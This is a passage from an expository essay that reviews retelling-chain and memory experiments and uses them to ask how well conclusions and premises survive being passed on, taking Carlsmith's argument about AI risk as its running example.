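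They then listed the facts in each abstract about the participants (such as their age, sex or number), the intervention (the treatment or habit under study), the outcomes measured and the conclusion. Raters judged whether each summary captured a fact fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it.

Repeated retelling damaged the conclusion most. Chain summaries represented it correctly less often than direct summaries of the same length. In the introduction to their paper, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the gap at about 25 percentage points, while their results section gives it as more than 15 points for conclusions that the summaries captured fully. The following table shows what the fully captured facts were about:

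| | 500 characters, chain | 500 characters, direct | 64 characters, chain | 64 characters, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38% | 35% | 29% | 14% |
| Intervention | 34% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Outcomes | 17% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Conclusion | 10% | 14% | 4% | 13% |

These are shares of the facts that survived, so they do not show how many facts of each kind the workers lost. Facts about participants can also start with a larger share, because an abstract can contain several of them but has only one overall conclusion. It is therefore more useful to compare the chain and direct columns. In the shortest summaries, the share of facts about participants was twice as large in the chains as in the direct versions, while the conclusion's share was less than a third as large.

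One of the abstracts reported a large study of coffee drinking. Coffee was at first associated with a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the analysis adjusted for smoking and other factors. As the summaries in one chain grew shorter, this distinction became harder to follow, and the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion. The adjustment is an intermediate step, and without it a reader sees only the first association, which points the other way. Someone at the end of this chain would have the wrong conclusion, which is worse than having the right one without the reasoning behind it.

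The length limit does not explain the gap, because workers who summarised the abstract directly had the same limit and did better. The researchers' full statement of the coffee conclusion, at 99 characters, is too long for the shortest summary, but "Non-smokers who drank coffee had a lower risk of death" would fit. The loss of the conclusion earlier in the chain explains only part of the gap. Even when workers received a version that still contained the conclusion, they were less likely to keep it than workers who summarised the original.

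Some workers summarized the best of the eight versions at the previous length. Their summaries generally preserved facts as well as, or better than, summaries written from the original abstract, perhaps because the earlier worker had already removed the jargon. The main exceptions were the conclusion and the general description of the intervention.

Workers who scored well on a quiz about the medical topic lost fewer facts when they summarised the original abstract, but in the chains their advantage in preserving facts was not statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this was because the text they received in the chains already contained errors. A knowledgeable worker could perhaps have spotted some of them, but her task was to summarise the text she had, and she could not check it against the original.

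The study also tracked key phrases such as "coffee" and "mortality". As a chain went on, the remaining phrases became more likely to survive the next step, while the remaining facts became less likely to. A summary can contain both "coffee" and "death" and still get the relation between them wrong, so readers who see the expected words may think a retelling is more faithful than it is. Keeping the original wording still seemed to help, since among summaries that preserved a similar amount of information, those with more of the original key phrases tended to lose less in later steps.

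Other chains have not shown such differences between kinds of information. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), people passed on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, in conversation. The researchers found that the category of information made no significant difference to how likely an item was to appear, disappear or become distorted. They could have missed small differences, but the result is a reason not to assume that every chain damages conclusions more than details, or the reverse.

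People outside the laboratory can also avoid the problem by forwarding the original. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, points out that digital media make exact copying easy and immediate, unlike oral tradition. The coffee chain is a better model of describing an article to a friend than of sending her the link.

### Why a premise is not like a step in a script

In the everyday-event chains, the most general description lasted and the details disappeared, whereas in the medical chains the main message suffered most and some details about the participants remained. This is probably because people can work out the purpose of a routine event from almost any part of it. Someone who reads that two friends asked for the bill knows that they had a meal, but knowing that a study's participants were between 50 and 71 years old doesn't help anyone work out the effects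 of coffee. So once a medical conclusion is missing or garbled, the next worker may be unable to repair it from the surviving details.

Arguments can have the same problem, because premises are not parts of a conclusion in the way that the actions in a script are parts of a larger event. Ordering is a *part* of eating at a restaurant, as Abbott and colleagues note, so someone who knows that the meal took place can be fairly sure that somebody ordered. If an argument were like a script, with the conclusion at the top and the premises underneath, we would expect the conclusion to survive and listeners to restore the main premises. But in the earlier example of the closed bridge, someone who hears only that nobody can drive to the station cannot tell whether the bridge is closed, the road is flooded or a marathon is passing through.

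Looking at the menu also serves the goal of eating, whereas a premise is a reason to believe the conclusion. The friends still had dinner even if the restaurant had no menus, but if the bridge is open on Sundays, the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to think the station is out of reach.

A conclusion can also be less general than its premises. The premise that power helps with almost any goal is much broader than Carlsmith's conclusion about an existential catastrophe by 2070. If retelling favours general statements, it might preserve that premise and lose the conclusion, or at least the date and the kind of catastrophe. Mesoudi and Whiten's result for everyday events therefore does not predict which part of an argument will last.

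Listeners may still have something like a script for parts of an argument. Most people know that companies tend to build things that make money, and from that they can reconstruct something close to Carlsmith's second premise, about incentives. His third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, has no such obvious counterpart in everyday life.

Listeners who have no suitable script may borrow one, much as Bartlett's participants replaced unfamiliar events with familiar ones. Many people have seen films in which machines come to hate their makers and turn on them. A listener could use that plot to connect "AI" with "catastrophe", and her version would be coherent and easy to pass on. If a critic then told her that machines don't hate anyone, she might give up the conclusion, even though Carlsmith's argument never relied on hatred.

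## Experiments in which arguments are passed along a chain

Some of the passages Bartlett sent along his retelling chains were arguments, and they lost nearly all their content after a few retellings. In his chapter on the method, *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reprinted in 1995), Bartlett explained that he wanted to study how the changes that many different people make to the same material combine. He did not measure whether the shortened arguments could still persuade anyone, which can depend more on which steps survive than on how many words do.

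Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, did measure it, and they knew of no earlier argument chains except Bartlett's. They wanted to explain how beliefs that seem plainly wrong at first, such as that the earth moves round the sun, can spread. Most research on retelling suggests that they shouldn't, because material tends to drift towards whatever people find easiest to take in. Claidière and colleagues suspected that good arguments allow such beliefs to spread. For that to work beyond a single conversation, people who have been persuaded must be able to persuade others.

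### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

In their main puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined", because the puzzle does not say whether Linda is married. But she must be either married or unmarried. If she is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is "yes" either way. The facts about who is married and who is looking at whom are premises of this argument, and the results for the two cases are intermediate steps.

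Claidière and colleagues first gave this puzzle, and another about the price of a bat and a ball, to 226 psychology students in 12 groups. The students answered alone several times over about four minutes. Those who still had the Linda puzzle wrong rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average. Students in six of the groups then discussed the puzzles with their neighbours and tried to reach a consensus, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers.

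The right answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, even where only 2 of 14 students, or 3 of 24, had started with them. Looking at other people's answers did not speed up improvement on either puzzle. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer when the talking began, and the group never found it. So discussion seems to have spread an argument that somebody already had, but not to have helped a group discover it when everyone was wrong.

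### Eight generations of one argument

Students in a discussion can ask questions and try a different explanation if the first one fails. To find out whether a written argument could persuade people without that help, Claidière and colleagues ran four parallel retelling chains online, each eight generations long, with 423 people in total. In the first generation, 30 people solved the Linda puzzle and wrote an argument for their answer. People in each later generation answered the puzzle themselves, then read the right answer with an argument for it from someone in the previous generation. They could then change their answer, and they wrote their own argument.

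The researchers calculated two figures for each generation. *Influence effectiveness* is the share of people who start with the wrong answer and switch to the right one after hearing an argument. *Transmission effectiveness* is the share who start with the wrong answer, switch, and then give a complete correct argument themselves. People counted only in the first figure have accepted the conclusion but have no full argument to give the next person.

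Neither figure changed detectably over the eight generations, though influence effectiveness may have risen slightly. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that transmission effectiveness stayed at about 40 percent.

People did more than copy what they read. One participant received a 23-word note that listed the two cases in clipped phrases, and wrote back an argument of nearly 100 words that first explained that there are only two possibilities and then worked through each in full sentences. Scoring this chain by matching words would have shown a great deal of change. Claidière and colleagues instead scored it by whether the argument still convinced people, and it did.

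### Only complete arguments moved on

However, the design kept incomplete or incorrect arguments from being passed on. After each generation, the experimenters kept only the complete and correct arguments by people who had started with the common wrong answer, then drew one at random for each chain to pass on.

The rule about starting with the wrong answer makes the result more impressive, because every argument after the first generation had gone through someone who needed convincing. The rule about completeness makes it less impressive. About six in ten of the people who started with the wrong answer either kept it or switched without being able to give the full argument. The experiment did not pass on what they wrote, although outside the laboratory they would have been the next person's source.

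The results over eight generations therefore show that an argument does not become less convincing with repetition if people understand and rebuild it each time. This contradicts the simplest version of the erosion idea, in which every retelling makes an argument a little worse. The results do not show how often an argument would survive being retold by eight people without an experimenter intervening.

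### Rebuilding an incomplete argument

Claidière and colleagues also tested what happens when the argument arrives damaged. They gave the Linda puzzle to 295 new people. After answering, about half read a complete argument and the others read an incomplete one, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". These are the results for the people who started with the common wrong answer:

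| | Read a complete argument (119 people) | Read an incomplete argument (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched and gave a complete argument | 32.8% | 15.4% |
| Switched without giving a complete argument | 16.8% | 6.8% |
| All who switched | 49.6% | 22.2% |

The incomplete arguments convinced fewer than half as many people as the complete ones. But 18 of the 26 people they convinced (69 percent) went on to write a complete argument, compared with 39 of the 59 people convinced by a complete argument (66 percent). This is direct evidence of reconstruction, because the 18 people supplied steps that nobody had given them.

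The similarity of the two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' power calculation implies that groups of this size would reliably reveal only a very large difference, such as 66 percent against 34. The 26 people were also unrepresentative. An incomplete argument is hard to follow, so most of those it convinced had probably already worked out the rest themselves. Another 91 people read an incomplete argument and stayed wrong, and about one in seven of all who read one rebuilt it.

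Which part was missing also matters. "Not matter Linda's marital status" leaves out both cases, but it contains the idea needed to work them out. A reader who understands it can then check the cases against the puzzle, which is still in front of her. Similarly, someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 can work out the rest of the argument if she remembers to pair numbers from the ends.

### A chain without selection

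The figures below use the percentages in the table above to estimate what would happen if nobody selected the arguments. Claidière and colleagues did not observe these figures. They describe a chain in which everyone starts with the wrong answer and the first person hears a complete argument. A person who switches passes on the complete argument if they can give it, and an incomplete one otherwise. If a person is not convinced, they pass on nothing and the chain ends.

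After one retelling, 32.8 percent of chains have the answer and the argument, and 16.8 percent have the answer alone. In the next retelling, a chain can have the complete argument either because a complete argument got through again or because someone rebuilt an incomplete one:

0.328 × 0.328 + 0.168 × 0.154 = 0.133

It can have the answer alone in two ways as well:

0.328 × 0.168 + 0.168 × 0.068 = 0.067

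Repeating the calculation gives the third row:

| Retellings | Answer and complete argument | Answer alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 16.8% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 91.9% |

If anything, this overstates how persuasive the answer alone is. Some people who switched gave a wrong argument, not just an incomplete one, and a wrong argument would probably convince fewer people than the hint about Linda's marital status.

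Chains lose the argument and the answer at about the same rate. With each retelling, the number of chains that still have the answer falls to about 40 percent of what it was, and at every stage about two thirds of those chains also have the complete argument. Chains with only the answer never become the majority, because a person who has only the answer can persuade few others.

The Linda puzzle differs from the earlier example, in which each of seven claims had its own 90 percent chance of surviving a retelling. There, the conclusion usually outlasted the full set of premises because it could be repeated without them. In the Linda puzzle, the conclusion needs its premises, since listeners already have a different answer and need a reason to give it up. A conclusion outlasts its premises only if something else keeps people repeating it, and the obvious candidates are the number of people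 who believe it and the standing of the person who says it.

### Majority opinion and authority

Claidière and colleagues tested the effects of both majority opinion and arguments. In one experiment, people answered the Linda puzzle and were then told how 50 earlier participants had supposedly answered. Some were told that 45 had said "yes", and others that only 5 had. In both groups, nobody who had started with the common wrong answer changed it. Other participants saw the same numbers along with an argument for each of the two answers. Of these, 62 percent switched when "yes" was the majority answer and 47 percent when it was the minority answer. With about 30 people per group, that gap could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of moderate size.

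Authority was more effective: 39 percent of those who had been wrong accepted "yes" when the experimenters simply told them it was correct. The figure was 78 percent when the experimenters also gave a complete argument. The paper's discussion section describes the first group as approximately half, though the results give 39 percent.

Of the 22 people who accepted a bare conclusion on authority alone, seven then produced a complete argument for it. That is about 12 percent of everyone in that condition who had started with the wrong answer, not far below the 15 percent who rebuilt an incomplete argument in the earlier experiment. Comparisons between experiments are rough, but it makes sense that the bare answer helps. Someone who knows that the answer is "yes" can stop wondering whether there is enough information and look for the reason, which doesn't take long with a puzzle this small.

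The other 15 had the right answer but no complete argument for it, and the answer did not spread much further. None of the 22 mentioned that the experimenters had told them the answer. Instead, they gave their own arguments, most of which were incomplete or wrong. When Claidière and colleagues showed three of the wrong arguments to new participants, only one of the 35 who started with the wrong answer ended up with both the right answer and a correct argument for it.

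The researchers then wrote the missing appeal to authority themselves. They showed new participants an argument, presented as another participant's, saying that the answer was "yes" because the experimenters had said so. Of the 28 people who started with the wrong answer, four switched. None of the four gave a correct argument, and only one repeated the appeal to authority. So a trusted source could persuade people of a conclusion without an argument, but a second-hand report of what the source said was much less persuasive, and hardly anyone passed it on.

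People may cite their sources more often outside the experiment. Participants had to write an argument supporting their answer to a logic puzzle, and they may have thought the researchers didn't want "someone told me." In conversations about current affairs, people often say where they heard something, and the executives' p(doom) figures circulated with their names attached. Whether this kind of trust can also justify a belief is a separate question.

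### Hearing it from several people

In real communities, unlike in a single chain, some people find an argument on their own and others hear it more than once. Claidière and colleagues built a simple population model to see what difference this makes.

The model has generations of 1,000 people. In each generation, 10 percent find the correct argument unaided. Everyone else hears arguments from *N* randomly chosen members of the previous generation. If at least one of those arguments is correct, the listener accepts it and can repeat it with probability *T*, the transmission effectiveness. People who have the correct argument never abandon it. If *p* is the share of one generation with the correct argument, the share in the next is:

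0.1 + 0.9*T* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance of hearing at least one correct argument from *N* people. With a single source, it is just *p*. The population settles down when the share stops changing from one generation to the next, which means that *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*Tp*. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*T*)

At *T* = 0.5, only 18 percent of people end up with the correct argument, and even at *T* = 0.9, only 53 percent do. The share falls because each generation has fewer people to learn the argument from. If all 1,000 people start with it and *T* is 0.9, then in the next generation 100 people find it alone and 810 of the other 900 learn it from someone else, which leaves 910 who can teach it. The generation after that has about 837, and the number keeps falling until the 100 people who find the argument alone make up for the losses.

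This is the same result as in the earlier example of a premise that tellers sometimes restore. Here *r*, the chance that a teller restores the argument, is 0.1, because 10 percent of people find it unaided. The chance *q* that the argument survives a retelling is 0.1 + 0.9*T*, because a listener can either find it alone or learn it.

Having more than one source makes a large difference. The next table gives the final shares for three values of *T*. The lowest is the 0.328 from the experiment with complete arguments, and the last row shows the limit in which people hear from everyone in the previous generation:

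| Sources for each listener | *T* = 0.328 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 18% | 53% |
| 2 | 21% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 29% | 49% | 91% |
| Everyone | 40% | 55% | 91% |

Claidière and colleagues report that three sources are enough to raise the share above 50 percent when *T* is 0.5, though the formula gives a figure just below 50 percent. Either way, a population can keep an argument that a single chain would almost certainly lose. A second source helps because the listener has another chance to meet someone who still has the argument. This fits the earlier finding that people preserve material better when they learn it from two people than from one.

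The model depends heavily on the 10 percent who need no teacher. Without them, an argument with a single source would eventually disappear for any *T* below 1. With several sources, it could survive only if *N* × *T* were greater than 1, so that each person who had the argument passed it on to more than one other on average. At *T* = 0.328, that would take at least four sources. For the Linda puzzle, 10 percent is a reasonable guess at how many people find the answer alone. Far fewer people would independently work out Carlsmith's six premises, although many might come up with one or two.

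The model also assumes that bad arguments do no damage. A person who has the correct argument keeps it no matter how many people tell her that Linda's status is unknown. That is plausible for a proof, but it would be a strange assumption about AI risk, where informed people hear good arguments on both sides and sometimes change their minds in either direction.

### Chains that keep what works

In the model, listeners choose their sources at random. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people can see who is doing well. The researchers recruited 3,450 people and divided them into 20 populations of 12 generations each.

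The participants had to put six images into a hidden order. They could choose any two images to compare, and the computer swapped the pair if it was in the wrong order. They earned more for using fewer comparisons. People in only ten of the twenty populations could see how well members of the previous generation had scored before choosing whom to learn from. Everyone left a written description and a demonstration for the next generation.

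Two methods, selection sort and gnome sort, became much more common than any others. In selection sort, the player compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those that remain, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons and is easy to describe. In gnome sort, the player compares neighbouring images. When a pair swaps, she follows the misplaced image back until it stops swapping, then returns to where she left off. This can take as few as five comparisons, but each move depends on the result of the last one, and the player has to remember her place. Among 150 people who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort.

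Where people could not see scores, selection sort, the easier method, dominated nine of the ten populations by the last four generations. Where they could see scores, gnome sort dominated eight out of ten. Gnome sort was still difficult to learn, and nearly two thirds of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. It lasted because so many people in each generation chose to learn from someone who used it, which made up for the many who failed to learn it.

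Like the experimenters in the Linda chains, the score was a way of selecting good versions from outside the retelling and giving them another chance, though the parallel is rough. Without the score, the sorting populations drifted towards a method that worked less well but was easier to pass on. Arguments about AI risk have no such score. Listeners can prefer a speaker who is clear, confident or well known, but none of those qualities shows whether she has kept the step that the conclusion depends on. If the easiest version to repeat is the one that spreads, the single causal reason, that power helps with almost any goal, has a clear advantage over six conditional premises.

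In a follow-up study, Thompson and colleagues also found that people passed on complex methods mainly through demonstrations, although written descriptions helped too. People can demonstrate a way of sorting images, and in a sense they can demonstrate a proof by working through it in front of someone. It is less clear what demonstrating Carlsmith's third premise would involve.

Selection by results can also improve a solution without improving anyone's understanding of it. In an experiment with French university students, 14 chains of five people tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds. The average speed on a participant's last trial rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth, close to the maximum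 of 154. On a test of understanding, in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster, the students did better than guessing, but those in the fifth generation scored no higher than those in the first.

In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how the wheel is balanced, but most theories mentioned only one of these factors or neither. Only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that would have helped them learn about the other. The single-reason version of Carlsmith's argument could have a similar effect. A listener who has learned that AI systems might seek power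 because power is useful may keep thinking about the systems' goals and never ask about the incentives of the people who build them.

In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) argue that people came to adopt practices because they were given convincing reasons for them, not just because the practices were common or seemed to work. They argue that this made innovation much faster in the last several tens of thousands of years. As part of their case, they describe an experiment in which chimpanzees kept using a method they knew even after watching others use a more rewarding one. Chimpanzees can therefore get stuck with the first adequate method that spreads through a group.

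Their account covers millions of years, so it is speculative, but it is compatible with the wheel experiment. The students could see the speed of every wheel, so they did not need a reason to prefer one arrangement to another. When people can see less of the results, a better idea depends more on the reasons that come with it.

### From a puzzle to a disputed argument

Claidière and colleagues suggest three reasons why their arguments survived and Bartlett's did not: Bartlett's passages were longer, they had no particular relevance to the participants, and people had to memorise them, whereas the Linda chains asked people to convince someone. All three explanations are plausible. But experimenters also removed the failures from only one of the two sets of chains, so nobody can tell from these results how much each difference mattered. Purpose would be the easiest to test, by giving two groups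 the same argument and asking one to remember it and the other to persuade the next person with it.

Another difference, which may matter more than any of these, is that everyone in the Linda chains read the puzzle before reading anybody's argument, so each new participant got the premises directly from the experimenters. A retelling could lose only the intermediate steps, which follow from the premises with a little thought. Somebody who retells Carlsmith's argument has to pass on the premises too. If the retelling leaves out the premise that safe systems may be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, the listener cannot derive it from the rest.

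A fair test of Carlsmith's argument would run two kinds of chain without selecting which versions get passed on. In one, each person would see only the previous person's version, and in the other, each person would also see the list of six premises. If the chains with the list did much better, that would suggest that people mainly lose premises. If both kinds did badly, it would be more likely that people struggle to see how the premises fit together. Because Carlsmith's argument has more than one reasonable list of premises, scoring would be harder than for the Linda puzzle, where an outside coder agreed with the researchers about 95 percent of the time on how to classify an argument.

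A provable puzzle also makes it hard to separate understanding from agreement, because anyone who follows both cases has no grounds for disputing the premises and will accept the answer. But someone can understand Carlsmith's argument perfectly and still think it is wrong. Thorstad, for example, can state all six premises but doubts that the usual defence of them works. Under the definition of transmission effectiveness, he would count as a failure because he did not switch, even though he could pass the argument on more accurately than most people who believe it.

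Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have cared much about their wrong answers, and that some important beliefs are counterintuitive in deeper ways than the answer to a puzzle. They reply with examples from the history of science. Mathematicians quickly accepted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed limits to what a formal system of arithmetic can prove, even though it overturned ideas on which eminent colleagues had staked their careers. This example shows that committed people can give way to an argument, but it is weak evidence about the effects of retelling, because mathematicians who doubted the theorem could read the proof themselves instead of relying on a version passed along a chain.

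Whether a conclusion survives without its argument also depends on how committed listeners are to an answer of their own. People given the Linda puzzle were sure of their answer and ignored 45 strangers who disagreed. Someone who has never thought about AI in 2070 has no such answer to defend, so she may simply accept a friend's report that experts see a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 percent of such listeners believe the conclusion and repeat it, while only a third can repeat the argument. After three retellings, 86 percent of chains would still have the conclusion and about 4 percent would have the argument. A sceptical audience that passed on the argument equally poorly would lose the conclusion too.

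## What people can do with a conclusion whose reasons they have lost

A person at the end of a retelling chain may never have heard the full argument, but people also forget arguments they once followed. Someone who reads Carlsmith's report closely in March may remember in June only that it worried her. Her worry may still be a sound response to what she read. What she can do with it now depends on how she formed it and on what has replaced the reasons she forgot.

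### Opinions that people update as they go

*The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment* (Hastie and Park, 1986) distinguishes two ways of reaching a judgment. In a memory-based judgment, a person forms an opinion only when asked for one, using whatever she can recall. In an on-line judgment, she adjusts her opinion as each piece of information arrives and later reports it. Memory-based judgments should match what she remembers, but on-line judgments often don't, because she no longer needs the information once she has used it.

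Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, tested the on-line account with two fictional candidates for Congress, a Democrat and a Republican. They asked 356 adults on Long Island, New York, to rate 66 policies and personal characteristics that a candidate might have. The participants then read a one-page fact sheet that gave seven policy positions for each candidate. Half of them also answered more than 50 questions designed to make them think harder about the candidates. Between 1 and 31 days later, interviewers reached 211 of the 356 participants by phone and asked how they felt about each candidate and what they remembered.

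About 54 percent could not recall a single issue that either candidate had addressed. The extra questions helped only slightly. People who answered them remembered the general point of 1.06 of the 14 positions on average, while the others remembered 0.74. But most of the people who had rated the candidates on the first day still knew which one they liked. The group's earlier article, *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, had also found that people did not rely on the specific facts they could remember, but its tests took place within a single session.

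To explain these opinions, Lodge and colleagues calculated a score for how much each participant should like each candidate, based on her earlier ratings of his policies. They calculated a second score from only the policies she could recall. With all measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and party loyalty taken into account, the score from all the policies had a weight of 0.38 in opinions of the Democrat and 0.30 in opinions of the Republican. The score from recalled policies had weights of 0.15 and 0.06, neither statistically significant by the usual standard.

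The researchers concluded that people had used the policies to form an opinion and then forgotten the policies. That is probably right, but the evidence is less direct than it seems. Everyone read the same fact sheet, so the scores could differ only because of people's own political views, and a conservative might have disliked the Democrat without reading anything about him. The researchers had partly guarded against this by giving the Democrat two positions more typical of Republicans, and about 36 percent of the Republican participants liked him.

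People can apparently also keep an opinion after forgetting the arguments that persuaded them. Lodge and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which Watts and McGuire tracked how well people remembered the arguments in a persuasive message over six weeks. How much people remembered had no systematic effect on whether they kept the opinion the message had given them.

A person who forgets an argument may still have reasons for believing its conclusion. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, objected that most of these studies measure how much of the original information people can recall, which may not be what they have in mind when they judge. In a direct comparison, a measure based on material that people generated themselves was related to their judgments, while a recall measure was not. A reader who can't list Carlsmith's premises may still remember her own thoughts, such as a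 comparison with nuclear weapons that occurred to her as she read.

An opinion can also be more accurate than the memories that remain. *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986) found that people rated others' performance more accurately after a delay than right after watching it. The suggested explanation is that raters relied on a general impression, which kept more of the valid information and less of the irrelevant detail. If so, requiring people to justify every rating from specific memories could make the ratings less accurate.

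### Reasons that people supply afterwards

People who remember a conclusion but have forgotten the reasons for it rarely admit to having no reasons. When asked why they like a candidate, they search their memory for a suitable reason, and their opinion of the candidate can influence what they find. In the invented election, people who liked the Democrat tended to recall his policies that they agreed with. The estimated effect was sizeable but only marginally significant, and it did not appear for the Republican. Lodge and colleagues suggest that Republicans who had come to like a Democrat felt more need to justify their opinion.

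Beauvois and Cambon (1997) explain why honest reporting is so hard in these cases. If one piece of information leads someone to an intermediate judgment, and a second piece, combined with that judgment, leads her to another, she may remember the judgments but not the information. To say later how much each piece influenced her, she would have to retrace the whole chain, so it is easier to consult a general theory of what would influence a person in her position.

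A reader of Carlsmith, for example, might conclude that companies will have strong incentives to build APS systems, and infer from this that they will deploy some of them too early. Months later she remembers only the second claim. When a friend asks what convinced her, she says that companies are reckless. She gives this reason because it is the kind that convinces people, though it may have played no part in her thinking when she read the report.

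Lars Hall and colleagues gave participants a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of some of the statements they had rated. Many participants did not notice, and when asked to explain their answers, they argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. So a fluent defence of a conclusion is poor evidence that someone remembers the reasons that originally persuaded her.

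### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

People can lose the grounds for a belief gradually, by forgetting the evidence, or abruptly, when an experimenter tells them the evidence was fake. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates in which people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from false ones. They received scores, then learned that the scores had been assigned in advance. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low ones.

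*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) describes a similar experiment on beliefs about the world. Stanford students read about two trainee firefighters, one who later succeeded and one who failed, and saw how each had answered a test about taking risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker in the version half the students read and the cautious one in the other version. Some students then learned in detail that the researchers had invented the cases, that other students had received the opposite version, and that nobody involved in the experiment knew the true relationship between risk-taking and success as a firefighter.

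Afterwards, every student estimated what percentage of good firefighters' answers would be risky, and what percentage of bad firefighters' answers would be. The table shows the average difference between these two estimates in the second experiment, which had ten students in each group. A positive number means the students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

| | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Gap |
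|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the cases were fake | +54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | +39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | +39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

If the students had discarded the fake evidence completely, the gap in the last two rows would have been close to zero. Instead, about half the gap remained among students who had written no explanation, and two thirds among those who had. On this measure alone, the difference between those two rows could be due to chance, but the effect of writing an explanation was statistically clear when Anderson and colleagues combined this measure with two others of the same belief.

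Their first experiment, with 70 students, included a group that saw no cases. On average, these students expected good firefighters to give 25.5 percentage points more risky answers. The average was 36.0 among students who saw the successful risk-taker and then learned that the cases were fake, and −1.3 among those who saw the cautious one. The fake cases had pushed the two groups in opposite directions, and the correction did not bring them back together, though the second group did not quite end up believing that caution makes a good firefighter.

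In interviews afterwards, the students could describe the correction accurately, and none of them suspected another trick. They thought that the relationship they had read about was the true one and that the fake cases no longer mattered. One student who had seen the risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could believe the opposite.

The students' written explanations suggest why. Those who had seen the risk-taker often described a brave man who runs into a burning building while his timid colleague watches people die. Those who had seen the cautious man often described someone who weighs the dangers before acting. Either story is plausible without the two invented cases, so it could keep supporting the belief after they were gone. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, likewise propose that a person's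 belief depends partly on which causal arguments come to mind most easily.

These students therefore still had a reason for their belief, but it was a causal story they had made up themselves, which had replaced the evidence they started with. The same thing could happen to a reader who accepts Carlsmith's conclusion because of his probabilities and later hears that he has withdrawn them. By then she may have her own explanation of how an AI system would escape control, and the withdrawal would barely affect her because she no longer sees that explanation as depending on Carlsmith.

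Keeping such a belief is not always a mistake. Anderson and colleagues point out that even worthless evidence can draw someone's attention to a real causal mechanism or remind her of better evidence she had overlooked. But students who were shown that good firefighters are more inclined to take risks than bad ones, and students who were shown the opposite, seemed equally able to find support for what they had been shown, even though the two conclusions can't both be true. People should therefore be suspicious of an explanation they thought of only after accepting the conclusion.

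### Overestimating what one can explain

People often don't know that their reasons are missing. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. The participants then wrote a detailed explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. Their ratings consistently fell. People believed they understood how the devices worked in more detail than they did, which the researchers called the illusion of explanatory depth.

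In adults, the illusion of understanding is much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures and stories, according to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004). Someone who doesn't know the capital of Brazil usually realizes it, but most people have to try to explain how a lock works before they notice that they don't fully understand it. Mills and Keil also studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade to find out when people become aware of the illusion.

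Justifying a position is different from explaining how a lock works, since a person may know how something works and still be unable to say why others should agree with her about it. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil (2013) had people rate how well they could justify their position on an issue, write an argument for it, and then rate themselves again. The first ratings were too high, judging by the second, and the gap was larger for people who cared more strongly about the issue.

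This is awkward for arguments about catastrophe, because the people most likely to repeat them presumably care deeply about the outcome. It also applies to people who dismiss the danger, if they feel strongly about that.

However, comparing two self-ratings can't show what a person is missing, and it doesn't directly test the quality of her argument. A hard writing task might also make people more modest in general. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Someone who has just struggled to explain a lock may lower her rating of how well she understands economics, although she learned nothing about economics from the attempt.

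These experiments also do not show that people once had a good explanation and lost it, since most people have probably never known how a lock works. A study of forgotten arguments would have to confirm that participants could explain the argument at the start, then ask them to rate and defend it weeks later.

Discovering the gap doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work made them less sure that they understood it and made their political positions more moderate. Asking them for reasons in favour of their position did not moderate it. The result attracted attention because it seemed to offer a simple way to calm political arguments. When Crawford and Ruscio later ran close replications, participants again became less sure that they understood the policies, but their positions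 did not become detectably more moderate.

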